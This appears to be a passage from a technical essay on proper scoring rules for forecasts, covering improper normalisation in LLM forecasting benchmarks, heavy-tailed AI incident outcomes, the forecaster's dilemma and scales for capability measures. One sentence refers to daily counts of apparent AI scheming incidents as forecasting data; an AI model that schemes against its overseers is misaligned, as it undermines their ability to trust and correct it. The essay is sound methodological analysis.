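A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple baseline, such as predicting last year's value. One version is 1 − S/B, where S is the forecaster's score and B is the baseline's. If the organiser calculates it for each question and then averages the results, the rule is improper, because B depends on the outcome.

In general, multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y changes the best report. A forecaster then gets her best expected score by multiplying her probability for each outcome by w(y) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the skill score, the weight is 1/B.

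Suppose last year's count was 100 and a forecaster considers 110 and 200 equally likely this year. The baseline's error would be 10 or 100, and dividing her score by that error gives an outcome of 110 ten times the weight of 200. Under the CRPS, she would get her best expected score by reporting 91% for 110 and 9% for 200. Skill scores calculated this way discourage people from forecasting jumps.

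Subtracting the baseline's score avoids the problem, because the forecaster's report cannot change B. The difference S − B is therefore proper, but questions with large values still dominate unless the organiser also scores logarithms or divides by a past value. Dividing the average score over many questions by the baseline's average is a reasonable compromise. With hundreds of unrelated questions, a single outcome hardly changes the denominator, so forecasters gain little by misreporting.

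### Why dividing by the outcome rewards low forecasts

Dividing the CRPS by the realised value y weights each outcome by 1/y. For a point forecast, the result is the absolute percentage error, which is biased towards low forecasts. The same bias occurs when the forecast is a full distribution.

Suppose the logarithm u of the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The weight 1/y equals exp(−u), so the best report has a density proportional to

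exp(−(u − μ)²/(2σ²)) × exp(−u).

Completing the square shows that this is again a normal distribution for u, with the same standard deviation but with mean μ − σ². The forecaster should therefore multiply her median by exp(−σ²). With σ = 1, she should report 37% of the median she believes. This is how much she gains:

| σ | Best reported median, as a share of the true one | Expected score if honest | Expected score of the best report |
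|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.176 | 0.168 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.314 | 0.276 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.876 | 0.521 |

Some evaluators also cap the result so that a few very bad forecasts don't dominate an average. A cap of 5 barely changes the incentive here. With σ = 1, an honest forecast would exceed the cap only about 2% of the time, and the two expected scores would become 0.81 and 0.52.

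A cap can also make a score improper without any division. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to 0 incidents, 20% to 50 and 40% to 100, and the organiser caps the CRPS at 5 incidents. Her honest forecast would score 26, 16 or 26 uncapped, so with the cap it always scores 5. If she claims to be certain of 0, she scores 0 with probability 40% and 5 otherwise, which averages 3.

### Do recent benchmarks have this fault?

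Several recent benchmarks test whether language models can use written information to forecast a series of numbers. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (Zheng, Marcotte and colleagues, 2026) presents one called CAF-7M, with 904 test cases. The score for each case is the average CRPS over the forecast period, divided by the average absolute value of the actual series in that period and capped at 5. The division keeps series with large values from dominating, but it makes the score improper because the divisor depends on the outcome.

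The size of the distortion depends on which part of the forecast is uncertain. If the general level of a series is known and only the daily fluctuations are uncertain, the average over the period is nearly known in advance and the distortion is small. If the level itself is uncertain, the table above applies, with σ as the uncertainty about the level. The level may well be uncertain when a text announces a disruption or a policy change, which is the kind of information the benchmark is meant to test.

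The study's main comparison holds up fairly well. DoubleCast, a model trained on CAF-7M, has an average score of 0.231, against 0.278 for Chronos, the model it extends. It also beats Chronos in 71% of cases. Both models' scores have the same denominator in each case, so dividing by the outcome cannot explain these wins.

The order of the top two models is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has a better average (0.217) than DoubleCast but beats Chronos in only 62% of cases. The scoring rule would favor a model that happened to forecast low, although the prompts do not mention the score, so GPT-5.2 had no stated reason to lower its forecasts. GPT-5.2 had a separate advantage because Zheng and colleagues used it to select the test cases.

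Context-is-Key, an older benchmark with 71 tasks, has a milder form of the fault. Each task has five instances. According to *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark divides the CRPS by the average range between the highest and lowest values in the five forecast periods, then caps each score at 5. If the five ranges start equal and one doubles, the denominator rises by only 20%. It rises more if the instances tend to be volatile together. Because the denominator is a range, forecasters have an incentive to understate large swings rather than the level.

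Small differences on such benchmarks therefore need careful interpretation. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which a language model chooses among forecasts from a numerical model. On Context-is-Key, the method improved on one numerical model by about 4 to 6% and on another by 1 to 4%. For comparison, lowering every forecast by 9% would improve the expected score by about 4% with full division by the outcome and σ = 0.3. The effect on Context-is-Key is probably smaller, and nothing suggests that it caused the improvement, but only rescoring the forecasts could rule that out.

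The same study used a safer method for another benchmark, Time-MMD. It standardised each series using the mean and standard deviation of the training data alone, so the outcomes being forecast did not affect the scale.

A proper scoring rule matters even if no model tries to exploit the score. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find the documents a forecast needs. Its premise is that forecasts based on the right evidence should have the best expected score, and the paper notes that this requires a proper scoring rule. Under an improper rule, a model could use better evidence correctly and still score worse.

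To fix both faults without letting large series dominate, benchmark designers can first divide by the average absolute value of the history that the model sees. Some Context-is-Key tasks show only three to six past values, so this scale would be rough, but the score would remain proper. Designers can then replace every forecast value and outcome above a fixed ceiling, such as ten times the historical average, with the ceiling before scoring, instead of capping the score. For series that cannot be negative, this limits how much a wild forecast can worsen the score and keeps the score proper, but forecasters get no credit for distinguishing between values above the ceiling.

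## Scoring forecasts of rare, very large outcomes

Capping outcomes keeps wild forecasts from dominating an average, but a cap is unsuitable when the values above it are the ones that matter. A single AI incident, for example, could do more damage than all the others in its year combined. The usual scoring rules work poorly for forecasts of such outcomes, and the obvious way of judging them rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk.

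The standard model of a heavy tail is a power law, under which the probability of exceeding x is x^(−α) for x above 1. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1 and costs in millions of dollars, half of all incidents cost more than $2 million, one in a hundred more than $100 million and one in a thousand more than $1 billion.

### Which AI quantities may have heavy tails

Three quantities are candidates, and the evidence for each is thin:

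- **Harm or cost per incident.** Cases like the scam with 5,000 victims show that severity varies a lot, but not how fast the probability of still larger harms falls. Insurance offers an analogy: Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, compare power-law forecasts for bodily injury claims after car accidents.
- **Systems affected.** Copies of a model or a software package share the same flaws, so one fault can reach every user at once. This is a reason to expect a heavy tail, but not a measurement of one.
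- **Bursts of linked incidents.** The daily counts of apparent AI scheming described earlier vary more than a Poisson model allows, which is clustering but not a heavy tail. News coverage is more skewed. In the RiskNet data, 3.5% of incidents have more than 20 reports, compared with 1.0% under a geometric distribution with the same mean. The excess says little about how the tail continues beyond 20.

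A model of counts can easily acquire a heavy tail, as happens in some of the models of asylum applications that Zens and Bijak tested. In these models, the logarithm of the application rate changes by shocks from a Student t distribution, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. Zens and Bijak restrict the distribution so that the shocks have a finite variance. But the rate is the exponential of the accumulated shocks, and the exponential of a Student t variable has an infinite mean. The forecast count therefore has an infinite mean too, although the draws that cause this are so rare that a simulation may never produce one.

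### Infinite means and dominant outcomes

A power law has a finite mean only if α is above 1, and the CRPS is normally used only for forecasts with finite means. When α is 1 or less, its formula E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'| becomes infinity minus infinity. The CRPS can also be written as an integral over thresholds, which is finite for any α above ½ because beyond the outcome it adds up the squared tail probabilities, x^(−2α). A single forecast can therefore have a finite score when α is above ½ and at most 1, but an honest forecaster's expected score, ∫ F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx, is infinite. Her average score keeps drifting upwards as more incidents come in.

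Forecasts can still be compared in this case. If G is the true distribution, a rival forecast F scores worse in expectation by ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which is finite if the tails of both distributions have α above ½. An organiser should therefore subtract one forecaster's score from the other's on each incident before averaging.

Scoring the logarithm of the outcome removes the problem. If X follows a power law with tail exponent α, log X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, which is finite for every α. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS on the log scale is 1/(2α), or 0.5 for α = 1.

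Even when the mean is finite, one outcome can largely determine an average. If 100 incidents have costs at evenly spaced quantiles of the power law with α = 1, the largest accounts for 30% of the total cost, so a forecaster's natural-scale average depends heavily on that incident. On the log scale, the largest accounts for only 5% of the total, which makes the average more stable but gives little weight to the most damaging incident.

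### Nearly equal scores, very different tails

A forecaster can describe the far tail wrongly and still get almost the best possible expected score. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove this for every proper scoring rule, extending an earlier result about the CRPS.

Their argument uses a mixture. Let Q be the true distribution and P one with a much heavier tail, and let the forecast be M = λP + (1 − λ)Q for some small λ. However small λ is, the tail of M is eventually as heavy as that of P. Write S(M, Q) for the average score of M when outcomes follow Q. Because the rule is proper, M scores at least as well as Q when outcomes follow M, and P scores at least as well as M when outcomes follow P. Combining the two inequalities gives

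S(M, Q) − S(Q, Q) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(Q, P) − S(P, P)].

The bracket does not depend on λ, so if it is finite, the forecaster's loss shrinks to zero as λ does.

For example, suppose incident costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $1 million. One forecaster reports exactly that distribution. Another puts 99.9% of her probability on it and 0.1% on a power law with α = 1.5 that starts at $10 million. She gives a cost above $100 million a 1-in-32,000 chance, while the first forecaster treats it as practically impossible. The first forecaster's expected CRPS is $500,000, and the second's is only about $14 worse. If the second forecaster is right instead, the first does worse by the same $14. The log score penalizes the first forecaster more heavily in that case, with an expected loss of about 0.02 per incident relative to the second, but a difference that small is still hard to detect.

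Asking directly for the tail index α does not help, because no scoring rule can ensure that honest answers score best. Suppose a rule did reward honesty. Someone who believes in a distribution with α = 3 would say 3. If she then gives a tiny probability to a distribution with α = 1, the right answer becomes 1, because the heavier tail determines the index of the mixture. But her expected score for each answer has hardly changed, so 3 still has a better expected score than 1. The same argument applies to questions like "What is the largest possible number of incidents?" Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, asking for any fixed number of other features alongside the tail index does not solve the problem.

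Combining scoring rules does not solve the problem either. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) extends the result to whole classes of scoring rules and finds no benefit in using proper rules to assess tail behavior. It proposes calibration checks for the extremes instead.

That conclusion concerns the limit of ever larger values, which is rarely what an organiser needs. The number of computers an AI fault can affect is finite, and a regulator is more likely to ask about the chance of a loss above $1 billion than about α. The probability of passing a fixed threshold and the 99% quantile both have strictly proper scores. Under the theorem, some forecasts with the wrong tail score well, though not necessarily all, so a good score doesn't prove that the tail is right.

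### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Judging forecasts of extreme events this way favors whoever always predicts disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, after which an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter. The scientists were later acquitted.

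Suppose the chance of a major AI incident is 5% each month, and that 5 of the next 100 months have one. An honest forecaster says 5% every month and an alarmist says 90%:

| Forecast every month | Brier score, all 100 months | Brier score, the 5 months with a major incident |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Scoring only the cases where the outcome was extreme is the same as multiplying each score by a weight of 1 for extreme outcomes and 0 for the rest. As with skill scores, a weight that depends on the outcome changes which forecast gets the best expected score. In this case, it is a forecast that an extreme outcome is certain.

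The dilemma also affects forecasts of full distributions. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, the unconditional forecaster knew only the overall distribution, and the extremist knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 to every forecast. The last column shows scores under a proper rule that counts only thresholds above 1.64, which 5% of outcomes exceed.

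| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The perfect forecaster scores badly on the largest outcomes because most of them depended heavily on luck, which no one could have forecast. When the predictable part of an outcome is large enough, the extremist no longer scores better. The dilemma is therefore worst for outcomes that are hard to predict, as capability jumps and AI disasters are likely to be.

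*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) stresses that sorting by outcome is enough to cause the bias, and gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the shop reviews its forecasts only on such days, they will look too low even if they are calibrated. Similarly, an organizer who picks the benchmarks that jumped last year and then asks who foresaw the jumps will favor people who forecast jumps everywhere.

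Organisers can safely select cases by what forecasters said beforehand. For example, they can review every month in which a published baseline put the chance of a major incident at 10% or more, whether or not one happened.

### Proper rules that emphasise the tail

To emphasise extremes without causing the forecaster's dilemma, a score has to weight thresholds or regions of the forecast, and count every outcome. For example, the threshold-weighted CRPS can give a weight of 1 to every threshold at or above a high value r, fixed in advance, and a weight of 0 to the rest.

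The alternatives build on the log score. With f as the forecast density, the censored likelihood score is

−log f(y) if y is above r, and −log F(r) if it is not.

Outcomes below r are all treated as the same event, "no extreme". The conditional likelihood score is

−log[f(y)/(1 − F(r))] if y is above r, and 0 if it is not.

The conditional version measures only how well a forecast captures the shape of the tail. A forecaster who expects a major incident every month and another who expects one every century get the same score if they agree about how severe such incidents are. The conditional version should therefore be used with a score for the probability of passing r.

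The earlier pair of deepfake forecasts, one Poisson and one geometric with a mean of 10 incidents a month, shows how the rules differ. With r = 30 and probabilities in place of densities, the scores are:

| Rule | Poisson, outcome 10 | Geometric, outcome 10 | Poisson, outcome 40 | Geometric, outcome 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 0.000 | 0.016 | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0 | 11.9 | 3.3 |
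| Censored likelihood | 0.000 | 0.054 | 28.2 | 6.2 |

In every month with 30 incidents or fewer, the geometric forecast scores slightly worse because it allowed for a surge. A single month with 40 incidents makes up for about 400 such months under the censored likelihood score, but only about 44 under the threshold-weighted CRPS. The censored likelihood score therefore better suits an organiser who mainly fears forecasters who rule out disasters.

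The threshold-weighted CRPS also has the problem with infinite means, because it weights all thresholds above r equally. Weighting each threshold x above r by 1/x fixes this and is equivalent to scoring logarithms above r. The censored likelihood score doesn't require a finite mean, but it requires a density, so it can't score a forecast that consists of only a few quantiles. It also gives an infinite penalty if the forecast assigned zero density to an outcome above r that then occurs.

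### Tails of different sizes

A forecasting exercise may pool questions whose extremes differ in size, such as losses in thousands and in billions of dollars. A scoring rule is tail-scale-invariant if multiplying all excesses over the threshold r by a constant does not change the score differences between forecasters. The threshold-weighted CRPS does not have this property, because making the excesses a thousand times as large does the same to the score differences. The censored likelihood score is tail-scale-invariant, because rescaling adds the same constant to every forecaster's score when the outcome is above r and leaves the scores unchanged when it is below.

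An organiser who wants a distance-sensitive rule with this property can replace every value x by max(x, r) and apply Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS, which measures error relative to the forecast's spread. The resulting rule is still proper, but it worsens the scaled CRPS's problem with rare events. If a forecaster gives a probability p to passing r, and the outcome then exceeds r by exactly the average amount she expected, the relative error is about 1/(2p). For p = 0.1%, that is 500. The score is undefined if she gives no probability to values above r. The rule is therefore suitable only when r is low enough for outcomes to pass it fairly often.

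### What tail-weighted rules cost in data

Most outcomes fall below a high threshold r and carry little information about the tail. If 1% of incidents exceed r, a sample of 500 would be expected to contain five that do. At that rate, the 362 incidents Stanford HAI counted for 2025 would include three or four, but identifying them would require a record of each incident's cost.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting reduced the perfect forecaster's CRPS advantage over the unconditional forecaster from 0.11 to 0.001, a much smaller share of the score. They also tested how often each rule distinguished a normal distribution from a Student t distribution with the same variance, using sample sizes that put an average of five outcomes in the extreme region. For the most extreme regions, the ordinary log score had much higher statistical power than the weighted rules.

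Neyman and Pearson showed that if one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test for telling which one adds up the log of the ratio of their densities over all outcomes. This sum is the difference in log score, and a rule that ignores part of the data cannot do better. The result does not apply when both forecasts are wrong, as they usually are. One forecast can then be better in the centre and worse in the tail, and the organiser needs a tail-weighted rule to detect this. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that even suitable scores can require large samples for rare events, and it offers no way to avoid this.

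### Scoring only the largest outcomes

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger found a way to compare tail indices with proper rules after all. They take the k largest of n outcomes and divide each by the next largest, Y*. If the quantity has a power-law tail and Y* is large, these ratios approximately follow a pure power law with the same α. The score of a forecast is then the average

(1/k) × Σ S(F_tail, Yᵢ/Y*),

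where the sum runs over the k largest outcomes and F_tail is the power law that the forecast implies. The organiser can also use the forecast's actual distribution above Y*, which tests the fit at that level and not in the limit.

Scoring only the largest outcomes does not reward forecasters for exaggerating how often extremes happen (the forecaster's dilemma), because the forecast is also restricted to large values and rescaled. The theorem of Brehmer and Strokorb does not apply, because the method scores only a power-law tail. A mixture of two power laws is not itself a power law, so a forecaster cannot hide a heavy tail by giving it a tiny weight λ in a mixture. However, the rule is proper only for this tail, not for the full forecast.

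The log score for one ratio z is −log α + (α + 1) log z. Suppose the six costliest incidents of a year cost $400, $90, $50, $30, $25 and $20 million. Dividing the first five by the sixth gives ratios of 20, 4.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.25, whose logarithms average 1.21. A forecaster with α = 1 averages 2.42, and one with α = 2 averages 2.93. Without the $400 million incident, the averages would be 1.52 and 1.59, so most of the evidence favoring α = 1 comes from that incident.

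The best-scoring α is one divided by the average logarithm, here 0.83. This is the Hill estimator. Its estimate of 1/α has a relative error of roughly 1/√k, which is 45% for five incidents and 10% for a hundred. The organiser has to choose k small enough for the power law to hold but large enough to limit this error. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger recommend calculating the scores for many values of k and using a range in which the ranking is stable.

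Their theory assumes independent outcomes from a single distribution, though differences in scale had only a minor effect in their simulations. It also requires the score to grow more slowly than z^α, so the outcomes must still have a finite mean for the CRPS, but not for the log score. In the insurance data, the ranking of five models stayed the same when the policyholders were divided one way but changed when they were divided another way. AI incidents may be at least as varied as the policyholders, since they range from scams to traffic accidents.

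### Do more capable language models forecast worse?

How a scoring method treats large errors can reverse the conclusion about which forecasters are better. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 29 language models from seven providers for forecasts and compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 114 points, to Claude Opus 4.6, at 155. Most comparisons include 26 to 30 models, because some models failed to give usable answers and a few tests included an additional, smaller model.

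The main test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. The researchers had AI players play each game, froze it at some turn and wrote a report describing the world. The language models then forecast a civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score at seven horizons. The answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each forecast consisted of five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, which the researchers joined with straight lines to calculate the CRPS. They used Brier scores for matched yes/no questions, such as whether the treasury would grow.

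The results are rank correlations across models, where a positive value means that more capable models forecast better. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.42 under the CRPS (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02) and +0.45 on the yes/no questions. The type of question does not explain the reversal, because it also appeared when the researchers derived yes/no forecasts from the same five quantiles for the four quantities that often decline. The correlation there was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

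Merrill and colleagues attribute the failure to accelerating growth that may suddenly break. They tested this on simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially until an intervention, and on several kinds of real data:

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation under the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Game worlds | Shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Game worlds | Longest horizon | −0.42 |
| 50 simulated epidemics | Up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
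| Linear growth with a similar drop | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 US state-seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1,339 US state-seasons | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| Influenza, 50 US regional seasons | Pooled | +0.14 |

The measles data are the best real-world evidence because they include every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had stopped following its earlier trend, and that choice penalizes extrapolation.

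The reversal in the game worlds is fairly robust. It persisted whichever provider the researchers left out, and the correlation strengthened to −0.68 when they kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families. But without the treasury questions it weakened to −0.26, which could be chance. Reasoning does not seem to remove the reversal, since the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that used their normal reasoning mode. The researchers ran most of the other experiments with reasoning at its lowest setting, but a partial rerun on measles with more reasoning changed little at long horizons.

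Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" did not improve forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and starting date made the COVID-19 correlation positive (+0.39), but naming the hyperinflation episodes had no effect. The models had learned the history, since four of them identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions.

### The role of the 90th percentile

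The reversal comes mostly from the highest of the five quantiles. In the game questions about quantities that can decline, the correlation for the 90% quantile's pinball score fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the 10% quantile barely changed. More capable models raised their 90% quantiles to follow the growth, which worsened their scores when the growth ended.

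The pinball score penalizes such errors lightly. At the 90% level, the penalty for each unit of overshoot is only a ninth of the penalty for each unit of shortfall. But a shortfall cannot exceed the outcome itself, while an overshoot has no limit. If 1,000 cases occur, a 90% quantile of 500 receives a penalty of 900, and one of 1,000,000 receives a penalty of 199,800.

More capable models had better high quantiles in one respect. Averaged over all the models, only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile in the game worlds at the longest horizon, and only 21% did for measles 16 weeks ahead. More capable models came closer to 90% in both. Their forecasts were also wider, so the fault was not a narrow distribution around a confident guess.

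These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that the overshoots happen in routine cases. For measles, the average model's 90% quantile was too low four times out of five. For overshoots to add as much to the total penalty as shortfalls, the average overshoot would have to be 34 times as large as the average shortfall. Some overshoots were very large. The best models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases, while three others, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3, averaged more than 100,000. Ranking the models keeps these three from dominating the correlation, but a few series can still dominate each model's average.

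### How far the result depends on the natural scale

One forecaster can have a larger average error than another on the natural scale but a smaller one on the log scale. Suppose ten outbreaks each end with 1,000 cases. The first forecaster predicts 1,100 nine times and 100,000 once, and the second always predicts 500. The first forecaster's average error is 9,990 cases and the second's is 500. On the log scale, the first forecaster's average error is smaller, at 0.55 compared with 0.69.

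Merrill and colleagues report no scores computed on logarithms. Their normalised scores, which adjust for the size of each series, still show a reversal, at −0.49 for the game quantities that can decline and −0.59 for hyperinflation. But normalising only keeps large series from outweighing small ones. In the example, the second forecaster stays far ahead when every error is divided by 1,000.

A check with different thresholds suggests that the scale matters. For measles 16 weeks ahead, the researchers calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10% to the 90% quantile of actual outcomes. More capable models did better at all nine, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55. The CRPS also covers thresholds beyond these nine, so the reversal probably comes largely from thresholds above nearly all outcomes, which cover a vast range in cases but a much smaller one on the log scale. The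 check also casts doubt on one of the paper's recommendations, to calculate Brier scores at several upper-tail thresholds, because stopping at the 90% quantile would have missed the problem.

The closest thing to a log-scale result concerns four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers compared models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For simulated epidemics 210 steps ahead, these were the CRPS values:

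| Model | Median, before further training | Median, after | Average without the extreme tenths, before | Average without the extreme tenths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 3,100 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 67,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

The researchers then took the logarithm of each CRPS and confirmed that further training harmed the larger model more. Because they took the logarithms after scoring, the results do not show how the models would rank if the forecasts were scored on the log scale. The medians are more informative. The larger model's typical forecast became much worse, while the smaller model's barely changed. An error as large as the larger model's would probably remain visible on the log scale.

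Some individual failures would also remain large on a log scale. In one hyperinflation forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a median about seven million times the actual value. This error is equivalent to 23 twofold overestimates on the log scale, compared with seven million on the natural scale.

The evidence therefore supports only the claim that more capable models have larger average errors in absolute units on series whose growth trend can break, because some of their upper quantiles are far too high. Whether their relative errors are also larger is still unknown, but this could be tested without new forecasts by rescoring the existing quantiles on a log(x + 1) scale. For measles, a second check would lower every quantile above a state's population to that population before scoring. This would keep the score proper and remove the impossible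 part of each overshoot.

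## Scoring capability measures that are not counts

The scoring methods for incident counts rest on five assumptions: zero means that nothing happened, one incident is a natural unit, there is no upper limit, the variance rises with the mean, and the organiser knows the outcome exactly. Few other AI measures satisfy all five:

| Assumption | Time horizon | Benchmark percentage | Capability index | Revenue |
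|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful zero | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Natural unit of one | No | One problem, in some benchmarks | No | No |
| No upper limit | Yes, but the test has one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Variance rises with the mean | Yes | No, it is largest near 50% | Not necessarily | Usually |
| Exactly known outcome | No | Only for a fixed set-up | No | Only after an audit |

### Durations and the unit of the offset

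A duration has a true zero, so it makes sense to score its logarithm. The usual formula for counts, log(x + 1), causes trouble because the 1 stands for a different length of time in each unit. Suppose a forecaster predicts a time horizon of 1 hour and the outcome is 2 hours:

| Unit | Forecast | Outcome | Error with log(x + 1) | Error with log x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 60 | 120 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
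| Hours | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Days | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Measured in days, the outcome is only a twelfth of the offset, so the transformation is almost linear. Measured in minutes, the outcome is 120 times the offset, well above the factor of 50 at which Bosse and colleagues consider the offset negligible.

The choice of unit can also change who wins. If one forecaster predicts 54 minutes, another predicts 4 hours and the outcome is 2 hours, the 54-minute forecast wins when the organiser works in hours (0.46 against 0.51), but the 4-hour forecast wins when the organiser works in minutes (0.69 against 0.79).

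Time horizons are always above zero, so the organiser can use the logarithm without an offset. Some durations can be zero, such as the outage that an incident causes. For these, the question text should give the offset with its unit, for example "one minute". Questions about money should also give the offset's unit, because it affects the error. For a forecast of $0.5 billion and an outcome of $1 billion, log(x + 1) gives an error of 0.29 if x is in billions of dollars and 0.69 if x is in dollars.

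The log scale also suits the uncertainty in time horizons, which METR bases on how long its tasks take skilled people. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of 4. These errors are proportional, so they are similar in size on the log scale for short and long tasks.

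Dividing a natural-log error by 0.69 converts it to doublings. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a forecast of 1 hour when the outcome is 2 hours is off by one doubling, or about four months of progress.

### Four ways to measure an error in a percentage

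For a benchmark score, an organiser can measure the error in points, in the logarithm of the accuracy, in the logarithm of the error rate, or in the logit. The logit of a score p is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. The table shows the size of the error for three forecasts that are each 5 points too low:

| Scale | Forecast 5%, outcome 10% | Forecast 50%, outcome 55% | Forecast 90%, outcome 95% | Question it answers |
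|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5 | 5 | 5 | How many more tasks in a hundred succeed? |
| Log accuracy | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.05 | By what factor do successes rise? |
| Log error rate | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.69 | By what factor do failures fall? |
| Logit | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | By what factor do the odds of success rise? |

The logit error is the sum of the two log errors. For the forecast of 90%, these are 0.05 for the accuracy and 0.69 for the error rate.

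Percentage points suit someone who earns a fixed amount for each completed task. The log error rate suits someone who pays staff to find and repair failures, because raising accuracy from 90% to 95% halves that work. Log accuracy is useful when scores are still close to zero and the forecast is about whether a model can do a kind of task at all.

The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose they predicted 88% and 99%, and the outcome is 95%. In percentage points, the 99% forecast is closer (4 against 7). But it implied one failure per hundred tasks and there were five, so its log error rate is off by 1.61, compared with 0.88 for the 88% forecast. The 88% forecast is also closer on the logit scale (0.95 against 1.65).

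METR's model of time horizons gives a reason to use the logit. For a task that takes a person the time t, the model sets the chance of success p so that

logit(p) = β(log h − log t),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the time horizon doubles the odds of success on every task. A score then rises from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to about 95%. On this model, a logit error on tasks of one length is a log error in the time horizon multiplied by β.

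The model is least reliable close to 100%. METR found that language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and one alternative it tried caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%. If a small share of failures comes from such lapses, or from faulty test problems, the last few tenths of a point are weak evidence of capability. The logit scale gives them a lot of weight, because the step from 99.8% to 99.9% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

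### Scores at 0 and 100

The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%. This is a practical problem because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% on ExploitBench. With that outcome, every forecast below 100% has an infinite logit error, however close it was.

When a benchmark consists of separate problems, an offset of half a problem removes the infinity:

log((s + ½)/(n − s + ½)),

where s is the number of solved problems and n the total. Unlike an offset for a duration, this one has a natural unit. With 43 problems, as in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, solving the last problem moves the value by 1.12, about 12 times as much as solving the 22nd. With an offset of 5 problems, the factor falls to 2.7. The organiser can choose the offset by deciding how much the last problem should count, as long as the choice comes before the forecasts. For benchmarks whose score is not a share of solved problems,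 the offset has to be in points.

Chance also affects scores less near the ceiling than in the middle. If a model has the same chance of solving each of 43 problems, luck gives its score a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points when that chance is 50% and 3.3 when it is 95%. Counts, by contrast, vary more as they get larger.

Once a benchmark is saturated, transforming its scores cannot recover the differences in capability that it no longer measures. If one forecaster expects a model just good enough to solve every problem and another expects a far better one, both will predict 100%, and a score of 100% will make both forecasts correct. The organiser can only switch to a harder benchmark or ask when the score will reach a given level.

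### Indices with an arbitrary zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no meaningful zero, so Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every value without changing what the index says about any model. The logarithm would change, and with it the ranking of forecasters. Suppose an index ends the year at 160 and two forecasters predicted 144 and 180:

| Scale | Forecast of 144 | Forecast of 180 |
|---|---|---|
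| Points | 16 | 20 |
| Log of the index | 0.105 | 0.118 |
| Log of the index minus 100 | 0.310 | 0.288 |

Scoring on the natural scale avoids this. Shifting the index leaves the CRPS unchanged, and stretching it multiplies every forecaster's CRPS by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

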